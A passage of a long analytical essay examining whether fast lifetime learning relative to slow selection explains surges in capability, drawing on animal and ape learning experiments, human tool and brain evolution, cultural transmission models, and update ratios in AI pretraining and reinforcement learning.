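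But like Hatakeyama's formula, this one contains no term for how fast the animals respond, so their speed does not affect the result as long as the birds adjust before they lay. Pagel and colleagues also doubt the highest limits, which are 25 to 50 times the present rate of global warming. The formula assumes that plasticity itself does not reduce the birds' fitness and that it works equally well in conditions no living bird has experienced.

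### The argument from ice-age climate

Human ancestors lived through the unstable climate of the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. In *Built for speed*, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how culture evolves, argue that this instability favoured animals that could learn, including from each other, because animals can adapt faster by learning than by genetic change.

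The best way to adapt depends on how quickly conditions change. According to *A World Queerer than We Supposed*, an outline of the argument by Richerson, social learning works best for changes that take between a fraction of a generation and several tens of generations. Genes can keep up well enough with slower changes. When changes are faster, what others know is mostly out of date, so animals do better to learn for themselves.

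The lag model gives a rough idea of where genes stop being enough. If the best value swings back and forth in a regular cycle, and r is again 0.025, the genes follow these shares of the swing:

| Length of the cycle | Twenty-year generations | One-year generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 20% | 97% |
| 10,000 years | 90% | almost 100% |

A thousand-year climate cycle is too fast for genes to follow in an animal that breeds as slowly as humans do, but not in one that breeds every year. The cycle lasts fifty human generations, which is near the slow end of the range in which Richerson expects social learning to work best.

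The climate did change on this timescale. High-resolution cores of ice and sediment, published in the early 1990s, showed large climate swings within a thousand years or less during the last ice age. Neco and Richerson, in *Was human evolution driven by Pleistocene climate change?*, report that newer cores show these swings growing over several ice ages, while brains became larger and tools more sophisticated. However, only a few such cores reach back eight glacial cycles, and two trends can both rise over several hundred thousand years without one causing the other.

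*Built for speed* also gives evidence against a simple version of the argument. Brains grew in many mammal lineages during the last few million years, which fits the idea that an unstable climate favours learning. But only one of those lineages developed complex traditions, although all of them lived through the same climatic deterioration. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describe the ape that humans evolved from as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on tools. On their account, its descendants came to depend heavily on culture, which changed their life history and lengthened their childhood. A longer childhood would tend to lengthen generations too, so genes would lag further behind environmental change and learning would become even more valuable.

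### Why copying need not help a population

Copying may not make a population better adapted, even if unstable conditions favour it. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Its environment can be in either of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. Some snerdwumps sacrifice some fitness to find out which state it is in. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

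Suppose the right behaviour gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0, and finding out for oneself costs 0.5. Individual learners then always have a fitness of 1.5. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment is reset to one of the two states at random, so it actually changes about once in twenty generations. If p is the share of copiers in the population, their average fitness is

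1 + 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p)

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has recently checked the environment. The copiers' fitness is about 1.9, so they spread. As they become common, more of them copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment, and fitness would fall to 1, the same as for animals that chose at random.

Copiers stop spreading when they do no better than individual learners, which in this example happens when they make up 89% of the population. Both groups then have an average fitness of 1.5, the same as before anyone copied, although most of the population now uses culture.

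Rogers assumes that culture changes so much faster than genes that it settles almost instantly. This makes the speed gap as favourable as possible, yet average fitness still doesn't rise. To raise it, the snerdwumps would need to lose less fitness in finding the right behaviour. If that loss fell from 0.5 to 0.25, average fitness would rise to 1.75.

Human culture plainly helps people survive in places where their ancestors could not, so the model must leave something out. Rogers lists four possibilities. Copiers might imitate successful individuals, or find useful behaviours easier to pick up. They might improve what they copy, so that its value accumulates. Or they might decide whether to copy based on how good the available information is.

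The last of these can make a large difference. Suppose every snerdwump copies first, can tell without losing fitness whether the copied behaviour works, and investigates only if it doesn't. The whole population then has the right behaviour every generation. A copied behaviour fails only when the environment has changed, which happens 5% of the time, so the average fitness lost to investigating falls to 0.025 and average fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.975. Copying is no faster than before, so the gain comes from judging which behaviours to keep.

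*Simulating cultural and biological evolution through large-scale online experiments*, by Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, reports a similar experiment with people. Participants judged whether a display had more blue or yellow dots. A simulated gene determined whether they saw the dots, which carried a penalty, or were "copiers", who saw only the answer of someone from the previous generation. The colours swapped every ten generations. Copiers made up 70% of the population after ten stable generations and 61% two generations after a swap.

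In a second experiment, Morgan and colleagues told participants that the colours could change, and let some copiers see the answers of all 40 members of the previous generation. This raised the rate of copying to 74% in stable periods, but the rate fell to 28% after a change. When copiers saw only one answer, the rate fell from 47% to 34%. People who saw a single answer chose the opposite about a third of the time, because they knew it might be out of date, while those who saw a large majority went against it only 8% of the time. Following the majority therefore made the population slower to notice that the answer had changed, although it is often suggested as a way to avoid Rogers's result.

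### Simulations of learners in changing worlds

Faster environmental change favours faster learning only up to a point. In the simulations of *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), agents moved between two environments, and their learning rate could evolve. When the environment rarely changed, they evolved to learn slowly and settle on precise behaviour. As changes became more frequent, they evolved to learn faster, because they had less time to benefit from each environment. When changes became too frequent, the learning rate fell again, sometimes to zero, because the conditions an agent learned from would soon disappear.

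Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, found that learning can also alter what animals inherit. Their agents foraged for two kinds of food, each abundant in a different season, and being good at finding one meant being bad at finding the other. Agents that could not learn split into two groups of specialists, while those that could learn evolved an inherited aptitude midway between the two, from which they could adapt to either food as the seasons changed.

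In the mathematical model, an agent's skill runs from 0, which is best for one food, to 1, which is best for the other. Slow learners can move only a little way from the aptitude they inherit. Agents do best when they can move 0.5 in either direction, because an agent born in the middle can then reach both extremes. If plasticity carries a penalty, the ability to move further increases the penalty without any benefit to that agent. The outcome depends on the speed of learning relative to the length of a season.

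It is hard to explain how flexibility evolves when each animal meets only one environment in its life. An animal that could have coped with a drought is no fitter if the drought never comes, and it is less fit if the ability has drawbacks. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated 1,000 organisms that developed in response to a cue from their surroundings, with a penalty for being responsive. When the environment changed every 4,000 generations on average, the population adapted to each new state and then lost its responsiveness. When it changed every generation, the population evolved the right response to all ten environments despite the penalty.

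Rago and colleagues argue that natural selection produced flexible organisms in their simulations because too little genetic change could accumulate between environmental shifts to produce well-fitted inflexible ones. Given enough time in one environment, a population reaches the best fixed trait and then loses its flexibility, which carries a fitness penalty. If the environment keeps changing too soon, the population never reaches that trait, and the flexible responses that helped in one environment remain to be improved in the next. Lowering the mutation rate had a similar effect.

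An animal's lifespan also affects whether it learns alone or copies others. In the model of *The importance of life history and population regulation*, animals with long lives and few offspring did more individual learning than those with short lives and many offspring. The environment is more likely to change during a long life, so many of the adults a youngster could copy have outdated knowledge. A long-lived animal also has more time to make up for what it loses by learning alone. When learning alone reduced a youngster's chance of joining the adult population by 5%, lifespan made a clear difference, but at 1% the difference largely disappeared.

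At the same rate of learning, a longer life widens the gap in speed between learning and natural selection, but in this model it also makes animals rely less on copying each other. A wider gap could therefore come with animals passing on less knowledge.

### Tracking a change and going beyond it

A changing environment explains well why animals learn and why some stay flexible. It explains a surge in capability much less well, because in these models the environment determines how much an animal can usefully learn.

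An animal's best behaviour might swing back and forth once every thousand years. If the animal always did what would have been best a year earlier, it would never be off by more than about 0.3% of the full swing. With a twenty-year generation, adjusting once a year is only 20 times as fast as adjusting once a generation. Adjusting every second could remove no more than the remaining 0.3% error. Faster changes, such as a predator's approach, do require faster learning, but escaping a predator a thousand times does not by itself make the next generation more capable than the last.

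The timing is also a problem for the climate argument. The climate of the past 11,000 years has been much calmer than that of the last ice age, yet in that time people have taken up farming, built cities and reached the Moon. If the main pressure on human capability had been the need to keep up with a changing climate, progress should have slowed when the climate settled. Richerson and Boyd's account fits this history if the ice ages favoured the ability to learn from others and people later used that ability for other purposes, but the later growth would then need a separate explanation.

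Capability could keep growing if learners themselves changed the environment they had to adapt to. When one group invents a better bow, its neighbours need better defences, and each improvement creates a need for another. Faster learning might then speed up the contest. But people can build on earlier inventions only if others pass them on.

*Built for speed* identifies an obstacle to developing traditions that build on themselves. Like simple copying, the ability to learn things too complex to invent alone is useless until others know such things, and those things cannot develop until many individuals have the ability. Richerson and Boyd suggest that this is why many animals became better learners during the Pleistocene but hardly any developed such traditions. They conclude that human ancestors must already have had some unusual traits that got them past this obstacle.

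## Fast-learning animals and early humans as tests of the claim

One of those unusual traits could have been fast learning itself. If the speed of learning relative to natural selection is enough on its own to cause a surge in capability, other lineages with a similar gap between the two speeds should have surged too, and human capability should have risen sharply soon after our ancestors began to learn faster. Experiments can show whether other species have a similar gap. Fossils and stone tools give rough dates for the human surge, but nobody can measure how fast an extinct animal learned.

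### How many trials animals need

A honeybee sticks out its tongue when it tastes sugar. According to *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning*, 40–60% of bees do the same for a scent alone after it has come just before sugar once, and they can remember the link for up to three days. Fruit flies can remember for up to two weeks that an odour once came with an electric shock, provided their surroundings stay the same. *Ants learn fast and do not forget* found that ants trained once to link an odour with a reward did as well in later tests as ants trained six times, even after three days. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* suggests that extra trials mainly increase the number of bees that have learned at all, and may do little to strengthen each bee's memory.

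Faster learning doesn't seem to make bees less flexible. Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, trained bumblebees to expect a reward in yellow flowers and then moved it to blue ones. The bees that learned to choose yellow fastest were also quick to switch to blue, and faster learners tended to remember better overnight. Some colonies learned faster than others, so differences in learning speed may be inherited, in which case natural selection could have acted on them.

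Wild birds can learn just as quickly. In *Applying movement ecology models to comparative cognition experiments*, Pritchard, Hurly and colleagues (2025) let 14 male hummingbirds in the Canadian Rockies feed once from an artificial flower, then removed the flower and filmed the birds as they came back to look for it. The birds learned the location after one feed. They did worse when the nearby landmarks were also gone, even after twelve more feeds.

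To compare such different tasks, Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, measures what an animal has learned in bits. If there are m situations, each with one right action out of n, learning all of them perfectly takes

m × log₂(n) bits

Choosing correctly between two actions takes 1 bit of information, and matching an animal name to the right one of 26 pictures takes 4.7 bits. Getting through a maze with one two-way choice followed by five three-way choices takes 8.9 bits. The following table uses Meister's rough estimates and his formula for imperfect learning.

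| Learner and task | Amount learned | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse: freeze at a sound that came with a shock | 1 bit | 1 |
| Mouse: find the way to a reward in a maze | 8.9 bits | about 10 |
| Cat: get out of a puzzle box | about 8 bits | 5–20 |
| Child: learn a new animal name | 4.7 bits | a few |
| Mouse: turn a wheel according to the side on which a picture appears | 0.8 bits | about 10,000 |
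| Professional golfer: land a shot near the hole | at least 11 bits | about 180,000 |

Mice, cats and children all learn roughly one bit per trial when the task suits them. The result for mice comes from a maze study, *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which the mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour and often improved abruptly from one minute to the next. But a mouse learns over 10,000 times as much per trial in the maze as in the wheel task.

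Meister suggests that mice find some connections much less plausible than others and need far more evidence before acting on them. For example, nothing in a mouse's ancestry links turning a wheel to getting a drink. The mouse's brain may also lack neurons that respond specifically to the events in the task, and have to develop them first. On either explanation, what an animal learns quickly depends heavily on what selection has prepared it to learn.

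The golfer learns about as little from each stroke as the mouse does from each turn of the wheel. Meister points out that people live long enough to spend ten thousand hours on a skill like golf or the cello. Some of the most distinctive human abilities therefore come from very slow learning that a short-lived animal would not have time for.

### The speed gap in a mouse and a chimpanzee

A wild mouse grows from a newborn to a parent in about six weeks. At two brain updates a second, the rate Pope assumed for people, it gets 7.3 million updates per generation. Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies, which went through 47 generations in nearly two years, would have had about 2.6 million. If a chimpanzee generation lasts 25 years, a chimpanzee gets about 1.6 billion updates per generation. A person gets 1.26 billion if a human generation lasts 20 years and 1.9 billion if it lasts 30.

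The gap between the speed of learning and the speed of natural selection is therefore about the same for chimpanzees as for humans. Elephants and large whales also have generations of twenty years or more, so their gaps should be of similar size. Humans don't stand out from apes if we count lessons instead of brain updates, either. At ten lessons a day, a mouse learns 420 things in a generation, a person 73,000 and a chimpanzee 91,000.

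Someone who thinks speed alone is enough could reply that human brains learn faster per second. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and if they also learn three times as fast, the gap between learning and natural selection would widen threefold. But the gap is already more than 200 times as wide in chimpanzees as in mice, and chimpanzees show no surge in capability. It would be strange if another threefold increase were enough to put people on the Moon. The claim could still be true if there were a threshold just above the chimpanzee's gap, but nobody has given a reason to expect one there.

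### Apes and people on the same task

The largest measured difference in learning speed between people and apes comes from *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023). A touchscreen showed four bonobos blue or yellow for a second and then, after a short pause, the same colour or the other one. Two of the bonobos had to press the left button after blue then yellow, and the right button after any other sequence. For the other two, the colours were reversed. Correct answers earned food. Each bonobo did at least 2,300 trials, and none learned to tell the two orders apart. Five college students learned a similar task in about 22 trials. Their test ended once they got 80% of their last 20 answers right, so they must have understood the task almost at once.

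On this task people learned at least a hundred times faster than bonobos. The result agrees with earlier evidence. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found that animals confuse short sequences even after thousands of trials. Lind and colleagues propose that other animals remember each event only as a fading trace. After an animal sees green and then red, the red trace is stronger because it is fresher, but the animal has no record of the order itself. Language and cooking both depend on order, so a better memory for sequences might explain a good deal about human culture. But this would be a difference in what humans can remember, and an ape without such a memory might not catch up however many trials it had.

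In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025), Reindl, Seed and colleagues argue that arbitrary tasks like this one make apes look worse than they are, because nothing about blue and yellow screens suggests that their order matters. In the team's version, an experimenter drops a ball of paper towel and a piece of food into an upright tube. If the towel goes in first, it blocks the tube and the food stays within reach. If the food goes in first, it falls through into a box. No chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart within the planned limit of 300 trials, but one did after 324.

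Only two chimpanzees reached the final stage of the version without the physical connection, and neither completed it, so the experiment can't show how much the connection helped chimpanzees. It did help people; without it, children found the task hard until they were ten or eleven. Children speak in well-ordered sentences long before that age, so a learner can fail this test and still handle order well elsewhere.

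The students also had advantages over the bonobos. They had written instructions to collect happy faces and avoid sad ones, and the best two scorers would get a gift card. They had probably spent years doing exercises on paper and screens. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes how much such experience can matter. Monkeys had to find out by trial and error which of two objects hid a reward, with a new pair of objects each time. At first they were right on about 65% of second trials, but after about 60 pairs this rose to 98%, because they had learned to stay with a choice that worked and abandon one that didn't. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that most apparent differences in intelligence between vertebrate species come from differences in how they perceive a task, how well they can perform the movements and how much they want the reward.

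Gao, Su and colleagues (2017) taught seven chimpanzees the rules of rock-paper-scissors. According to Live Science's *Chimps Can Play Rock-Paper-Scissors at 4-Year-Old Level*, the chimpanzees needed an average of 1.7 sessions to learn that paper beats rock, 3.1 to learn that rock beats scissors, and 14.3 to learn that scissors beats paper, which completes the circle. When all three pairs came up in random order, five of the seven learned to choose correctly at least 90% of the time, after an average of 307 sessions.

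PBS reports that children aged three to six learned the three pairs in about seven, six and five sessions. They took more sessions than the chimpanzees on the first two pairs, but the counts are hard to compare because the chimpanzees had to be right 90% of the time before moving on, whereas the children needed only four correct answers in a row. A child who guessed would get four in a row one time in sixteen. The clearest difference was that children changed their choice straight after an error, while chimpanzees often took several sessions to correct themselves.

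Apes can also remember a single event better than young human infants can. In *Development of long-term event memory in preverbal infants*, Nakano and Kitazawa (2017) showed infants a video previously used with great apes, in which someone in a King Kong costume bursts through one of two doors. When shown the video again a day later, apes and infants of 18 and 24 months looked at the right door before it opened, but infants of six and twelve months did not. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can also recall where someone hid a useful tool three years earlier, after seeing it happen four times.

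People learn some things far faster than apes, and language is one reason. Meister notes that a person can explain a card game in minutes, while a monkey would need months to work out the rules. The explanation saves the listener from considering thousands of wrong hypotheses. But this advantage requires a language and someone who already knows the game, so it is at least partly a product of passing on knowledge. It could have sped up a surge that had already begun, but it can't have existed before people had anything to teach each other.

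### Toddlers compared with chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. On the first view, which they call the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains give people better memory, faster learning and better reasoning of every kind. If so, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on all tasks. On the second view, children have special skills for understanding and learning from other people, and use these skills to acquire most other human abilities.

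They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities. The other six concerned other individuals, such as following a person's gaze. These are some of the average scores:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
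| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, which is hard to reconcile with a general human advantage in learning. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high. Much of that difference comes from one task, solving a problem after a demonstration, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead would fall from 38 percentage points to 20.

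The similar scores on physical tasks may hide some difference in ability. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and lucky guesses reduce the difference in scores between good and bad performers. Children also did better than both ape species on the three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts and wishes.

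A common objection is that people designed and ran the tests. The children watched a member of their own species with a parent in the room, while the apes watched a human, often through a mesh panel. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no evidence that apes did better with their own kind. The apes had also grown up in close contact with people and were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness didn't predict either group's performance on the social tasks. Shyness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an ape could be at ease with a person and still find human gestures harder to read than a child does.

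The children had also been talking for about a year, so some of their lead could come from practice at learning from people, which the apes had much less of. The battery is only indirect evidence about learning speed, because it mostly records whether participants get the right answer in a handful of trials, without tracking how they improve. The children's greatest advantage was in using what someone else had just shown them, which fits an explanation based on retention better than one based on speed.

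### When the human surge began

The dates of the main changes in human history are uncertain, but their order is informative.

| Years ago | Change in behaviour | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools | Somewhat larger than a chimpanzee's, with no upward trend |
| About 2 million | Stone tools wherever early *Homo* fossils turn up | Rapid growth begins |
| About 600,000 | Toolmaking grows beyond what untrained individuals manage | Already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's |
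| About 12,000 | Farming | No known change that explains it |
| A little over 5,000 | Writing | No known change that explains it |

According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, the oldest known tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya, and the next style, the Oldowan, dates from about 2.9 million years ago. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Boyd said that australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans, had brains about 30% larger than a chimpanzee's after allowing for body size. Their relative brain size stayed the same from about 3.5 to 2 million years ago. Brains then grew steeply in early *Homo*, reaching 1,000 to 1,100 cubic centimetres by a million years ago, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee.

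In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date when people started to build on inherited techniques. They broke the making of each kind of stone tool into steps. For a baseline, they used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by people with no toolmaking experience, and tools produced by chipping stones at random. These show roughly how complex a tool can be when nobody has inherited the technique.

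Tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took one to six steps to make, which is within the baseline, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven steps, at most slightly above the baseline. After that, the number rose quickly to between five and 18. Evidence of hearths and of stone blades fixed to handles also becomes more common in this period.

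On these dates, brains began to grow about 1.4 million years before tools became much more complex, which is 70,000 generations at twenty years each. If larger brains learned faster, faster learning did not quickly lead to much more complex tools. Herrmann and colleagues also doubt that *Homo erectus*, which lived during much of this interval, had fully human social skills. Its childhood brain growth was more like a chimpanzee's, and there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups.

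Toolmaking may have lasted throughout the earlier period without becoming much more complex. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found that no gap between the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa was long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill. This could be an early case of people keeping knowledge without adding much to it, but individuals could equally have kept reinventing tools simple enough to work out alone.

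The date of 600,000 years ago is open to dispute. Richerson told Walker that a threshold of about six steps seemed arbitrary. Boyd sees clear evidence of accumulated culture only from 300,000 to 500,000 years ago, but would bet that it began at least a million years ago. The people in the baseline had modern brains, so an australopithecine might have needed help from others to invent a tool that those people could invent alone. Boyd also thinks that small bursts of technology may have appeared and died out among australopithecines, in which case there would be no single starting date.

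Stone tools are a small part of what early people made. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that attaching a stone to a handle requires several prepared parts and an adhesive, and is very hard to learn just by watching. Yet wood, fibre and glue rarely survive, and gestures and speech leave no direct trace. Richerson compares studying early culture through stone tools to looking through a keyhole. Fossil skulls are similarly limited because they record the brain's size but hardly anything about its internal wiring.

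Farming provides firmer evidence. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Americas and the Middle East, whose populations had been separated for thousands of years. A new mutation that made brains learn faster could not have spread between them in time, so any relevant genetic change must have come much earlier or happened separately in each place. Human capability grew most dramatically between the first farms and the Moon landing, over about 600 generations, with no known increase in how fast people's brains learn.

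### What a constant factor can explain

Pope gives the best defence of the speed explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that fast learning had always been there and that culture released its potential. This would explain why human capability surged only some time after brains began to grow, and why other species had no such surge.

On this account, the speed of lifetime learning can't explain why human capability took off when it did, or why it didn't take off in other fast-learning animals, because early humans and those animals already learned quickly. But human capability would have grown much less if people had learned much more slowly.

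For human capability, let s be the improvement that selection makes in a generation, L the amount people learn in that time and e the share of it that lasts. Total progress per generation is

s + eL

If L stays the same from one generation to the next, progress can speed up at a particular date only if something else changes, such as e. But L affects how much a change in e speeds up progress. On Pope's figures, with s set to 1, raising e from 0 to one part in 10,000 raises progress from 1 to about 120,000. If learning were half as fast, progress would rise to only about 60,000.

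Learning speed can explain the sudden acceleration only if people had passed on almost nothing of what they learned before it. Suppose they already kept one part in 20,000 of what they learned, then began to keep one part in 10,000. Progress doubles, from about 60,000 to 120,000. If they had learned half as fast, it would still double, from 30,000 to 60,000. So if Kulveit is right that animals pass on learning in many ways, speed may explain little of the acceleration, unless the knowledge those animals passed on had already levelled off, with almost nothing new added each generation.

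A constant learning speed can also affect when a surge happens if something else is slowly changing. In the store model, knowledge grows without limit once eb is greater than d, where b is the number of extra things each stored item helps people learn and d is the share of the store they lose each generation. Suppose e is 0.01, b is 0.8, and d starts at 0.5 but falls by 0.1% of its current value each generation as teaching improves. Unlimited growth then begins after about 4,130 generations. If people learn twice as fast, b is 1.6 and the growth begins after about 3,440 generations, which is about 14,000 years sooner. If teaching never improves, d stays at 0.5 and unlimited growth doesn't begin at either learning speed.

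A different defence is that human learning differs in kind from that of other animals. People may be unusually good at remembering sequences, understanding hidden causes or learning from a demonstration. Any of these abilities could have made long toolmaking procedures easier to pass on, and if one appeared in the last million years, it might help explain the timing of the rise in tool complexity. But accepting this defence means giving up the claim that speed is enough, because capability would then depend on what a learner can take from each experience. It would also leave the changes of the last 12,000 years unexplained, since people presumably had these abilities long before farming began.

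## Fast learning loops inside AI training

AI developers publish most of the numbers needed to compare the fast and slow loops in their systems, whereas nobody can measure how fast an extinct ape learned. According to Pope, anyone who suspects that training has accidentally created an inner optimizer like the one evolution produced should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters (its adjustable numbers) about a billion times more often than the optimizer around it. A billion is roughly Pope's estimate of how many times faster human lifetime learning is than natural selection.

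Several processes in modern AI systems might qualify as fast learning loops. For each, we need to know how many inner updates can build on one another before the next outer update, and whether anything the inner loop learned survives.

### Reading during pretraining

In pretraining, a language model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each token, a unit of about three-quarters of a word, from the tokens before it. Its predictions tend to improve as it gets further into a document, because it can use names, facts and habits of style from earlier pages. This is in-context learning, and each token the model reads is one inner update. Each outer update is an optimizer step, which changes the weights after the model has read a whole batch of text.

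*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives enough detail to work out the ratio. DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, so the number of optimizer steps was

45,000,000,000,000 / 100,600,000 ≈ 447,000

For the first 34 trillion tokens, the model read sequences of 64K (65,536) tokens. After that, DeepSeek lengthened them to 1M (1,048,576) tokens. The number of sequences in a batch was therefore

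100,600,000 / 65,536 ≈ 1,535 at first

100,600,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 96 later

The speed gap is the length of a single sequence, which was up to 65,536 inner updates per optimizer step at first and up to 1,048,576 later. This count leaves out the other sequences in the batch, which would bring the total to 100.6 million, because the model processes them all in parallel with the same weights, and nothing it learns from one can help it with another until the next optimizer step. Adding them would also hide the change DeepSeek made partway through training, when it made the sequences sixteen times as long and cut the number in each batch to a sixteenth.

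The length of a sequence is only an upper limit on the number of inner updates. DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and prevents the model from using one to predict another, so a web page of 2,000 tokens allows only 2,000 inner updates. Yudkowsky's measure, serial causal depth, gives a far lower figure. While a model of this type reads, information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones only once in each layer. This model has 40 layers, so its longest chain of dependent computations is about 40 layers deep. The chain gets longer when the model writes, because each new token passes through all the layers again as input for the next.

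*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an earlier report, describes two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 75.5 million and 94.4 million tokens respectively. Their sequences grew from 4K tokens to 16K, 64K and then 1M, so the speed gap could widen 256-fold within a single training run.

Pretraining lacks the imbalance that Pope had in mind, though. In evolution, almost all the activity takes place in the inner loop, within animals' lives. In pretraining, the outer loop uses more computation than the inner one, because computing the weight changes takes roughly twice as much computation as processing the text.

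When a text sequence ends, the system deletes the model's working record of it. But the optimizer trains on the same sequence, so some of its content enters the weights anyway. Natural selection can't do this, because a crocodile that learns to refuse toads doesn't change the genes it passes on.

### Long attempts between weight updates

Reinforcement learning of AI agents looks more like a series of animal lives. The model works on a task, perhaps for an hour, and can learn during the attempt, for example by reading an error message and trying a different fix. A program then scores the attempt, and the optimizer makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

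*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that learns to operate a computer. A full run has 1,000 weight updates, each using 2,048 parallel attempts (16 at each of 128 tasks). An attempt can last up to 100 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each. The speed gap is therefore at most 100 if we count turns, or 204,800 if we count tokens.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trains smaller models to work with long documents, using 1,024 attempts per training step. In each attempt, the model reads up to 64K tokens and writes up to 16K, for a total of at most about 82,000. This training takes only 50 or 100 steps.

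Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow: Towards LLMs That Adapt Continually*, mention a widely accepted limit of one bit of feedback per attempt when the score is pass or fail. A computer-use agent could write 200,000 tokens and give the optimizer one bit, much as an animal's whole life gives natural selection only a count of offspring. But the optimizer makes better use of its feedback than natural selection does, because it adjusts the probability of every action in the attempt. If the agent discovered a good method on turn 60, the update can make that method more likely next time.

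The outer loop is also much faster than evolution. *WAR* (2026) explains that in synchronous training, the next training stage can't start until every attempt in the current round has finished, so a few slow attempts delay it. In *Neos* (2026), which trains a model to combine web searches with reasoning about images, the attempts for each weight update take about 80 to 90 minutes. A human generation of twenty years contains over 100,000 periods of that length.

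Many developers no longer wait for the slowest attempt to finish before updating the weights. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a long attempt pauses while the weights change and then continues under the new ones. The software agents in *Li²SAO* (2026) can spend 300 turns and an hour on a task, and can receive newer weights between turns. If the weights change five times during a 300-turn attempt, each version handles about 50 turns, so the speed gap is a sixth as wide even though the attempt is as long as before.

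DeepSeek's system can interrupt an attempt at any token, save the model's working record and resume from the same place with new weights. This is like an animal receiving a later generation's genes partway through its life while keeping its memories. DeepSeek also found that allowing attempts of up to a million tokens continued to improve results on extremely long tasks. Longer attempts widen the gap between the fast loop within an attempt and the slower loop of weight updates, but the wider gap helped only where tasks needed the extra length. That effect is much narrower than the surge in capability we would expect if speed alone were the explanation.

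### Meta-learning and layers that change as they read

Some researchers have deliberately built a learner inside a learner. In meta-learning, an outer loop is designed to improve an inner loop's ability to learn. One well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few training steps. For each outer update, the system copies the starting weights, trains the copies briefly on different tasks and tests them. It then uses the test results to adjust the starting weights so that brief training works better, and discards the copies.

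According to Pope, the inner loop in this method used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation, and even after removing the loop entirely. The starting weights already supplied most of what the tasks needed. Pope concluded that a difference of several orders of magnitude in computation between the loops would be inefficient, and that developers had better ways to use their computation.

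This is now history, and it concerned one method on small problems. Developers could not remove in-context learning from a modern agent with so little loss, because an agent that forgot each error message as soon as it had read it could not repair a program. Pope's broader point about computation has held up better, since neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning comes close to evolution's imbalance.

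Another design gives a network layers that change some of their own weights while reading. Tiwari and colleagues cite versions from 1987, by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, and from 1992, by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In a simple modern form, the layer keeps a matrix W. It turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and then makes the change

W(new) = W + vkᵀ

where vkᵀ is the table of products of every number in v with every number in k. To look something up later, the layer multiplies W by a key. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, Wk gives back exactly the value stored with k.

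A matrix with 128 columns has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another. Beyond that, the stored values start to interfere with each other, so the layer could not keep a million separate facts even if it made a million updates while reading a million tokens. The system resets the matrix for the next document, and the ordinary weights, which determine the keys and values, change only at optimizer steps. The speed gap therefore again equals the number of tokens in the sequence.

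These layers fit the wording of Pope's warning sign best, because they change something like parameters. But the distinction may not matter much, because Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which language models use earlier tokens, performs the same calculation.

### Fast prompts and slow weights

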